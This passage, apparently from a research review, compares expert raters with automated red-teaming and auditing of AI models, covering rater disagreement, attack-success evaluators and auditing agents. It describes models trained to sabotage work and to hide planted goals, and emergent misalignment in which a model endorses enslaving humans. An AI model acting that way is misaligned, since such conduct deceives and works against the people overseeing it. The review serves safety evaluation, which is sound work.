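OpenAI reported a less favourable figure for clinicians in October 2025. Clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies to users in serious distress agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies they approved. If they approved half, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

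| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Mental health replies, eight factors | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Clinicians | Whether replies to distressed users were desirable | 71% to 77% raw agreement |
| Van Doren and Ford | 17 trained annotators | Harm in answers to attacks, four models | Alpha 0.53 to 0.82 by model |
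| Ford and colleagues | 17 and then 12 annotators | The same, eight models | Alpha 0.28 to 0.94 by model |
| STAR | Annotators, including specialists | Whether the model broke a rule | Alpha 0.50 |
| Gabriel and colleagues | 2 Hausa speakers | Harm in medical answers | Kappa 0.22 |
| Gabriel and colleagues | The same 2 | Clinical correctness | Kappa 0.70 |

This table isn't a sound basis for ranking the raters, because it uses different statistics and each depends on how varied the outputs were. But it is evidence against the assumption that professional training is enough to make raters agree about harm.

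### When disagreement is informative

Jafari and colleagues respond that low agreement isn't necessarily a defect, since disagreement between experts can reveal something an average hides. Suppose psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries because it recommends a doctor, and psychiatrist C gives it 2 because it never says it comes from an AI. The average is 3, which on the rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought the reply fit that description.

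Averaging also settles a policy question without discussion. Frequent disclaimers may discourage people from relying too much on a chatbot, but they may also drive away users who have no other support. The choice between C's standard and A's therefore affects people differently. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start, and that developers keep ratings from different outlooks separate and treat an output more cautiously when experts strongly disagree about it.

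This is a good argument if the disagreement is stable. If a psychiatrist would give the same reply a 2 one week and a 4 the next, the score doesn't express an outlook, and there is no real disagreement to preserve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of this instability in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person rated the same exchange, a "hello" and a routine greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Raters had to give a number even when, as with a greeting, they had little opinion to express.

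Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed a judgement on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. They had selected the cases for inconsistency, so these numbers do not measure how common the problem is. But such cases are why a test programme meant to learn from disagreement has to give raters some outputs twice.

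Repeating outputs cannot reveal every problem, because a rater who has misunderstood the rubric may misapply it the same way each time, as the two Hausa speakers might have done with their definitions of harm. Someone also has to ask raters for their reasons, as STAR does through written explanations and arbitration. In the Hausa study, reading the disputed answers exposed a gap in the rubric that a simple average would have hidden.

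To close that gap, Gabriel and colleagues decided to count any failure to give urgent advice in an emergency as harm, including nonsensical answers, but not to count nonsense in other situations. Under that rule, the share of harmful Hausa answers from the five smaller models fell from 38% to 25%. The models had not changed, and both figures are accurate under their own definitions.

### Ratings that change with the wording

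Even a rater with a settled view of harm may respond to how a text is written. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with PluriHarms, a collection in which 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They used a computer to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, so a rater who responded to the meaning should have given both prompts in a pair about the same score.

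One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. The danger is the same, but the second request sounds like an engineering problem.

Most ratings were steadier than that. In 281 comparisons on the three pairs, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. On many scales, a gap of more than 30 points would separate a mild harm from a serious one. On four other pairs, where one prompt was clearly worse, people rated the milder prompt as more than 15 points worse in 7.9% of comparisons.

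Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings lower the average harm rating.

That may be right, but the scale alone could produce the same pattern. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale, so the strict annotators might look consistent simply because they are strict. If so, removing the "inconsistent" annotators would make the verdicts harsher without making them more accurate.

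An employer could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. In the study, people's background, politics, psychology and behaviour explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Giving candidates reworded versions of the same item would test consistency more directly.

The evidence on wording rests on only three pairs of prompts, so a single ambiguous pair could account for much of the result. The annotators also rated requests rather than a model's full answers, which would contain more to judge. It is unclear how specialists would do. A reactor engineer would probably see at once that both requests meant disabling a safety system, as the conditional view would predict, but might be misled just as easily as the annotators by a request about poisons.

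### What counts as a successful attack

Rubrics and automated judges are supposed to remove this variation by settling in advance what counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that red-teaming researchers seldom do this explicitly. They reviewed 76 papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whichever automated judge they used.

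To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave the same outputs to eight automated evaluators from those papers. The outputs came from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, in answer to 520 harmful requests. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses to one of two attacks by hand, using a written guideline, and counted 48 as successful. Taking those labels as correct, the paper's counts give these hit rates and false-alarm rates for four of the evaluators:

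| Evaluator | How it decides | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | Counts any response without a stock refusal phrase | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifies the text as safe or unsafe | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | Looks for a clear instance of the requested behaviour | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Scores the response alone, without the request | 27% | 4.5% |

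All the evaluators rate most responses harmless, so their total success rates look fairly similar, ranging from 1.9% to 7.7% across the two models. But they disagreed on most of the successes. All eight rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes.

The choice of evaluator could reverse the conclusion about which model was safer. The first author's manual ratings showed almost no difference between the models, with attacks succeeding 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With OpenAI Moderation, they were 3.5% and 7.7%.

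The two tools made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama-3, 14 of which were requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It appears to have reacted to the dangerous words even though the responses declined to help. Surface cues can therefore mislead automated judges as well as people.

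The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. One of the evaluators, based on GPT-4o, rated responses from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found that 4.6% of attacks succeeded if a score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% if only a 5 counted, the rule some published papers use.

Many of these differences arise because "success" can mean either that the model did what the attacker asked or that the output could hurt someone. Human raters are also divided on this question. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The model complied, but nobody would believe the story. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

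The first author's guideline counted a response to a weapons or hacking request as harmful if the model supplied steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, it required a plausible harmful consequence. This policy is defensible, because a model should not try to help build a bomb even if its help would fail. However, the hand labels therefore do not measure physical danger, and neither does an evaluator that matches them perfectly.

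The labels are also one person's opinion, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. They note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. This is a practical reason to give specialists the factual questions in their own field.

### What people do with an answer

Expert ratings might be a poor measure of injury even if raters agreed perfectly, ignored the wording and shared one definition of harm. To check, researchers have to compare the ratings with what happens to people who act on the outputs.

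A professional guideline is a partial substitute. In the Hausa study, for example, an answer that told a tuberculosis patient to stop treatment after two months counted as harmful, because stopping early is a major cause of drug-resistant disease. The raters only had to recognise that the answer contradicted a rule based on what had happened to other patients, rather than predict the harm from experience. No comparable guidelines exist for most of the harms that worry AI developers, including weapons instructions.

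Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured outcomes directly in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Some participants had help from mid-2025 AI models, while the others relied on the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

The groups were nearly equal in size, and those percentages amount to four people in one and five in the other. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices finish the work, but it could not rule out a substantial benefit. By a standard calculation, AI help could have lowered the success rate by as much as about 9 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 6, which would nearly double it. If AI help had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have detected the effect less than a third of the time. Models have also improved a great deal since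 mid-2025.

The trial tested what novices achieve with a model, so it does not show that specialists were wrong to rate such models as dangerous. A biologist might correctly judge an answer accurate and complete, while the novice who received it failed because of poor technique or because they had asked the wrong question. The same answer might also be more useful to someone with some training.

A similar trial could test the raters. Researchers would save the answers each participant received and ask specialists who did not know the results to rate how much each answer would help. They could then check whether participants with more highly rated answers made more progress. Nine completions would be too few, so the researchers would need to score partial progress, such as how many steps each person carried out correctly. If the ratings failed to predict progress, a developer would have good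 reason to stop using them as estimates of danger, even if the specialists agreed with one another.

Mental health replies are much harder to test in this way. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." Psychiatrist A pointed out that a reply telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A study would have to follow users long enough to see that delay, and it could not ethically give people in crisis a reply that experts believed to be dangerous.

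## Which method finds more in direct comparisons?

Nobody appears to have compared expert judgement with structured red teaming on the same model. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, the British AI company Faculty and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared specialists working by hand with the same specialists using a program. Most other studies also compare people with software, so they test the effect of automation more directly than the effect of planning.

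### Biology specialists with and without ARES

In *Beyond manual red teaming*, Clarke (2026) reports that seven biology specialists from SecureBio probed two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. They used an ordinary chat window in one session and ARES in another. ARES is a program that writes questions on a topic the specialist chooses, holds whole conversations with the model and scores them against set criteria. The organisers varied the order of the sessions so that practice or tiredness would not favour one method.

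The specialists used ARES to generate hundreds of conversations. They held a median of five per session by hand, though some of these ran to 50 messages. Risk scores generally rose with ARES, but not all increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in "willingness" (how readily the model helped with a hazardous request), which rose significantly for both models.

Clarke attributes this to the number of conversations, which let the specialists see more cases in which the model helped. That number alone could have a large effect. If a model helps in 2% of conversations, the chance of seeing it help at least once is about 10% in five conversations and 98% in 200. A specialist who judged the model by its worst behaviour would then score it as more willing after using ARES, even if the program's questions were no better than the specialist's own. Finding a rare failure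 this way still improves elicitation.

The gain in recognition is less clear. Clarke does not specify whether the specialists or the program gave the scores, and warns that the higher scores might partly reflect how the test was set up. The specialists had mixed trust in the automated scoring because they found its reasons and quotations useful, but its scores did not match human judgement closely enough. Manual work remained better for creative or fine-grained exploration, especially when it required subtle knowledge of the subject.

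Seven people is a very small sample. In a sign test, which counts only how many people's scores rose or fell, all seven scores would have to move in the same direction for a significant result (p = 0.016), and six would not be enough (p = 0.125). Faculty also both built the program and wrote the account of it. Clarke leaves open whether ARES would work as well on models with stronger safeguards.

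Clarke does not report the number of distinct failures, which is the most important gap. ARES bases each new batch of questions on those that led to high-scoring conversations, so hundreds of conversations may contain many versions of one failure. Five long conversations by hand might reveal five different ones. The test shows that ARES produced far more material, but not that it found more kinds of harm.

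### Beginners with AI assistants

In a larger experiment, described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students with little experience to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI helpers that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half used the helpers first.

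The average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35 had no successes either way.

With help, the average student tried more kinds of attack (3.3 against 2.5) and more kinds of product, but covered hardly any more types of failure (2.6 against 2.4, not a significant difference after correction). Without help, the students as a group had already covered every type of attack and all eight types of failure on the researchers' lists. The help therefore spread existing ideas among more people, and could not have added a new type of failure to the results.

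The students judged whether an attack had succeeded, and in assisted attempts they could see the AI's verdict before submitting their own. The AI helper flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted to not spending much time thinking when the AI was helping.

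The students rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. But these ratings are a poor measure of harm. The students rated 133 assisted attempts high or critical and counted only 51 of all assisted attempts as successes, so at least 82 of the attempts rated high or critical had failed by their own count.

The change in success rates is also ambiguous. Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when help was available and 4.4% when it was not. Park and colleagues suggest that students learned from the AI's suggestions, and some students said the same. But seeing the AI flag nearly everything may have lowered the students' threshold for calling a reply a failure, which would also raise the success rate. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved help.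 This would separate the two explanations.

### Why Dreadnode's data say little about recognition

The figures people cite most often come from Dreadnode, a company that runs a website of AI security challenges. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They counted all of one person's work on one challenge as a single effort. Automated efforts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites these figures as a reason to give more of the work to AI agents.

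Dreadnode's software checked whether each player had solved the challenge, so nobody had to recognise a harmful output. The data are therefore useful for studying elicitation, but not for studying whether a program or an expert would notice that a plausible medical answer was dangerous.

The figures are not a fair test even of elicitation, because players chose their own methods. Players who could write an attack program may have been more skilled or determined than the rest, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But players had little reason to automate easy challenges, so automated attempts may have faced harder ones, which would hide some of the benefit. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards harder challenges.

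The "automated" group also included efforts that combined manual and automated methods. Of the group's 347 efforts, 187 were mixed and 160 were fully automated. The fully automated ones succeeded 76.9% of the time and the mixed ones 63.1%. Some players probably switched methods because their first approach was failing, so this difference doesn't show that human involvement reduced success.

Here too, automated sessions involved many more attempts than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8 in a manual one. The first figure must be too high, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain more attempts than the entire dataset. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. Which method finds more might therefore depend on how many attempts a programme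 can make.

### Generalists and subject experts

*A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, an older paper by Slack, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, compares which people make the best testers. The model tested was GPT-4, which is several generations out of date. Scale AI sells testing that combines people and automation, the approach the paper recommends.

The company asked 14 generalists, who were experienced red teamers without specialist knowledge, to get harmful answers about malicious software. It gave the same task to a group of experts in computing and information security. The generalists succeeded in 80% of conversations and the experts in 46%, but the experts' successes were more severe on average. A second group of experts, who saw examples of earlier successful attacks in some of their tasks, succeeded in 52% of the tasks without examples. The two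 expert groups had 27 members in total. An automated scanner had the lowest success rate, even though it counted any answer containing code as a success.

All the testers judged their own success and severity, so different standards could explain why generalists reported more harms and experts reported worse ones. Suppose a generalist counts any answer with suspicious-looking code as a success, while an expert counts only code that would work. Given identical conversations, the expert would report fewer successes, and those would be more severe on average. Different standards may not be the whole explanation, though, because Slack and colleagues noticed more sophisticated code in the experts' conversations when they read them.

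The generalists flagged 59% of their successful conversations as needing an expert to assess the harm fully. Successes that needed no expert therefore made up about 33% of all their conversations (41% of the 80% that succeeded), which is below the experts' 46%. The generalists would still have the higher success rate if experts confirmed more than about 28% of the flagged successes, but Slack and colleagues do not report how many they confirmed.

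The comparison suggests that attacking a model and knowing a subject are separate skills. Skilled attackers may elicit many outputs that they cannot assess.

### Auditing agents and planted behaviours

In all of these comparisons except Dreadnode's, researchers had no known correct answers to check the results against. They can create them by training a model to misbehave in a known way and then asking an auditor to discover how. Researchers increasingly use AI agents as the auditors, because an agent can repeat the test with no memory of the answer, while a person can take it only once.

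Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 test in which AI agents looked for a hidden goal in a model that Anthropic had earlier given to human research teams. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped considering others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in the original exercise.

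This result seems to favour people, but four teams are too few to establish that people do better. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The people and the agents also worked under different conditions, and Anthropic had used the same model while developing its agents, which may have inflated the agents' results.

More recent work tests many more models but uses no human auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or serving a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator, which did not know what to look for, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% when it had the most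 effective extra tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts.

One part of AuditBench comes close to comparing open-ended with structured red teaming. Some runs gave the investigator results from Petri, a program that turns written instructions into test conversations. Petri ran 106 fixed instructions against each model, and the investigator could read the 50 conversations that Petri scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could still chat freely with the model.

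| | Chat only | Chat plus Petri's results |
|---|---|---|
| All planted behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Excessive deference to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Behaviour concerning animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The overall rates are similar, but what the investigator found differed greatly between the two approaches. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's longer conversations can help with behaviours that single questions reveal only inconsistently. But its standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and do not cover the full range of possible problems. A developer who chose either approach based on its total would miss some problems that the other finds. It is unknown whether human experts would show the same pattern.

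### A person reading an agent's results

A test at Anthropic shows more clearly what a person can add. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions, scored them and wrote a report on each model. A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them.

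The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor identified all five models correctly, mainly by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. The auditor put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent elicited clear examples of sabotage from all three models, and its scores and summaries for individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage correctly. It lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. In a hypothetical set of 2,100 conversations, if 20 score 9 for misconduct and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.06. That small increase would be easy to miss, especially as the harmless models also misbehaved at times.

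The simple formula for finding a harm therefore needs a third step:

P(found) = P(elicited) × P(recognised, given elicited) × P(reported, given recognised)

The auditor contributed mostly to the last step. The agent's scores were also essential, because reading 2,100 conversations at one a minute would have taken 35 hours. Many of the most useful examples came from conversations the agent had scored highly for "bizarre" behaviour, which fits the idea that oddness is a good place to start investigating even when it doesn't prove harm.

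The experiment had only one auditor, Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the paper and does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. The saboteurs did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues also note that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. No person tested the models without the agent, so the result shows the value of adding a person, but not whether people or agents find more.

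### Volume, severity and new kinds of failure

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, point out that red teaming has no standard definition of success. The direct comparisons show this, because each counts something different.

| Comparison | What it measured | Who or what judged success | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
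| Clarke | Number of conversations, risk scores | Not specified | Not counted |
| Park and colleagues | Success rate, severity, breadth | The students, with AI verdicts in view | Impossible to show with a fixed list |
| Mulla and colleagues | Challenges solved | Software | None, since each goal was fixed |
| Slack and colleagues | Success rate, severity | The testers themselves | Not counted |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted behaviours found | A model with the answer key | Unannounced, but chosen by researchers |
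| Treutlein and colleagues | Saboteurs identified | Comparison with the answer key | Overt sabotage only |

There is strong evidence that automation produces many more attempts, and that more attempts usually reveal failures a short manual session would miss. The evidence on severity is weak because it relies on scores from people who knew which method they were using, or on scores of unclear origin. None of the comparisons measures whether people or planned programmes find more new kinds of failure. The tests with planted behaviours come closest, since the auditors did not know what to look for, but the researchers had already thought of each behaviour they planted. STAR's map of conversation topics does not measure this either.

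Counting new failures is difficult partly because someone has to decide what is new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique, confirmed vulnerabilities and scores novelty by their distance from known attacks and public test sets. This is better than counting conversations, but a new attack can produce a familiar harm, and new harms can also follow from ordinary questions.

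Researchers also can't use one method's findings as the answer key for the other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) shows why in a related task, finding errors in tests for AI agents. In one case, the experts missed that a reference solution had silently dropped two samples, but all five automated auditors detected it. Because the paper scored the auditors by their agreement with the experts, this correct finding counted against them. If experts set the answer key for a red-teaming comparison, a program could never outscore them by finding something new.

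A fair comparison would give both methods the same model and the same budget, then pool everything they found. Judges who did not know the source of each output would confirm the harms and group them into distinct kinds. The overlap would give a rough estimate of how many kinds both had missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that experts find 30 kinds of harm and a structured programme finds 20, with 12 found by both. The experts found 12 of the programme's 20, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the kinds that exist, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two methods together found 38, so 12 would remain undiscovered.

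This calculation assumes that the two methods find harms independently, which is unlikely. Harms that are easy to find with one method are often easy to find with the other, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. A developer should therefore treat the 12 as a minimum.

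## What happens to recognition when the harm is unfamiliar?

No direct comparison included a count of new kinds of harm, so the best measurements of how people cope with the unexpected come from outside AI. In studies of radiologists, chess players and people searching for rare objects, capable observers missed something in plain view. The causes varied and did not always include unfamiliarity.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

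In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had pasted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Only four radiologists noticed it. Eye tracking showed that most of the other 20 had looked straight at it.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means that people concentrating on one thing fail to notice another, even one that seems obvious afterwards. The radiologists who missed the gorilla knew what one looks like, but they were looking for small round growths. In the same way, a rater who checks a reply against 12 policies could miss a harm that none of them covers.

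*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five such studies in radiology, notes that some of them used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. Those studies avoid the fair objection that a radiologist loses nothing by ignoring a gorilla, since it has no medical meaning. The review also describes how radiologists who notice one abnormality become less likely to notice others in the same image. A rater who has already flagged a reply for a privacy breach may likewise stop looking before reaching a wrong drug dose.

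None of the novices who did the same task in the lung study saw the gorilla either, so expertise did not cause the blindness. It is unclear whether expertise generally helps people notice the unexpected. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites evidence that skilled basketball players are more likely than beginners to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball film, but it also argues that expertise can make people more blind to the unexpected.

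### Chess players and the familiar solution

In *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. They showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. Players could win in five moves with a famous sequence called smothered mate, or in three with a less familiar sequence.

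Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one piece moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players (number) | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
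| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

Everyone in the top four rows could therefore find the shorter win, but the familiar one interfered. It reduced the masters to roughly the level of Class B players, three standard deviations below them. The groups were small (50% of the international masters is three people), but the same researchers found effects of similar size with other positions.

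All the players saw smothered mate first and then said they were looking for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one searched for about as long as those who succeeded, a median of eight or nine seconds against seven to ten, so giving up early does not explain their failure. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a later experiment in which candidate masters said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for smothered mate. The players did not realise that their first idea was still directing their attention.

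Other experts badly underestimated how often players would miss the shorter solution. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. A company would therefore be unwise to estimate how much its raters miss by asking other raters.

The effect has a limit. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. People stick with the familiar idea when it is good enough. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent not to worry about a child's fever and suggests a dose of medicine. A rater might recognise this as overconfident medical advice and give it a moderate score without noticing that the dose is for an adult. The first label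 was correct but incomplete, so nothing prompted the rater to look for another.

Among these players, more skill meant less fixation, which complicates any claim that experience makes people rigid. But the grandmasters knew the better solution well enough for it to come to mind within seconds, and nobody knows a harm that well when it is new to everyone.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures made from overlapping, see-through photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

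Only the tools' rarity had changed in the last condition, since they were no harder to see and everyone knew what to look for. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and spend less time searching before deciding that nothing is there. Both hits and false alarms usually fall.

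Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and in American airport screeners. People can also miss one rare type of target when they are looking for many types. In a game described by the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players screened luggage for 78 forbidden items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

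For AI raters, this means a hit rate measured on red-team transcripts may not hold in ordinary traffic. If raters behaved like the people in the laboratory, they would catch 93 of 100 harmful outputs in a set where half were harmful. If the same 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary outputs, they would catch 70. Most flags are already false when harms are rare, and rarity may also make raters miss more of the harmful outputs. No one seems to have measured whether this happens with text.

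### How rarity differs from unfamiliarity

A harm is rare if it seldom turns up, and unfamiliar if no one has learned or written down what it looks like. Either can occur without the other, but people confuse them because new harms often begin as isolated cases.

| | Raters have learned the harm | Raters have not learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the outputs | A frequent policy violation | A new habit that an update has spread through most replies |
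| Rare in the outputs | Working instructions for a nerve agent | A single strange reply of a kind nobody has described |

Familiar and unfamiliar harms also need different remedies. An employer can make a known harm less rare by planting examples in the raters' queue. Airports and hospitals have reason to want such a fix, but it is hard to get right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly, and only one improved detection. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms. This approach cannot work for an unfamiliar harm, because nobody can plant examples of something they haven't thought of.

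An unfamiliar harm can also be hard to recognise when it is common. If a harmful pattern appears in most of a model's replies, raters soon get used to it, and replies without it may start to look strange.

None of the experiments tested a fully unfamiliar harm. The radiologists knew what a gorilla was, the chess players could find the shorter win, and the searchers had seen many tools. They had the knowledge they needed, but failed because their attention was misdirected, a competing idea interfered, or their threshold had changed. A rater facing an unfamiliar harm can fail in the same ways and also lacks the knowledge. It is reasonable to expect worse performance, but these studies cannot show how much worse.

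### Outputs that look harmless to everyone

In some cases, no amount of attention would help. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as an obsession with a certain animal, and had it produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model (trained it further) on this small set of examples. The second model often acquired the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that a model trained only on number sequences might name cats as its favourite animal and add a joke about purring.

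When the first model had learned to give malicious answers, the second sometimes gave them too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. They looked for traces of the traits by reading the data and by asking language models to classify it, but neither method worked reliably.

This is one of the few relevant AI studies in which people examined model outputs and failed to find the problem, but it isn't a fair test of trained raters because a list of numbers is harmless to read. The danger is the list's effect on another model, and the list contains no cue whose meaning a person could learn. On the conditional view of intuition, a specialist should do no better than anyone else here and would be wrong to feel more confident.

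The effect's practical importance is uncertain. Cloud and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The paper focuses on models with published weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues first found the effect.

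### Results that researchers did not expect

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave answers like these about a fifth of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists later studies that produced it in other ways, including in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks.

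Before publishing, the team ran an informal survey to find out whether other researchers could have predicted the results. Respondents read a long list of real and invented results, without being told which were real, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising. This was a sensible way to run the survey, because people who know what happened tend to believe they would have predicted it.

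The survey concerns only prediction, so a surprise of this kind isn't evidence that experts misjudge outputs in front of them. Even someone without training would have easily recognised a reply in favour of enslaving humanity as alarming once the model had produced one. The harm was hard to find because nobody had a reason to ask a coding model about its views on humanity. Such a surprise is a reason to test broadly after every change to a model, including changes that seem minor.

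Measurements may eventually predict failures that people did not foresee. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict which answers would go wrong afterwards. But they knew which kind of failure to look for, because Betley and colleagues had already described it.

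### What biology experts expected

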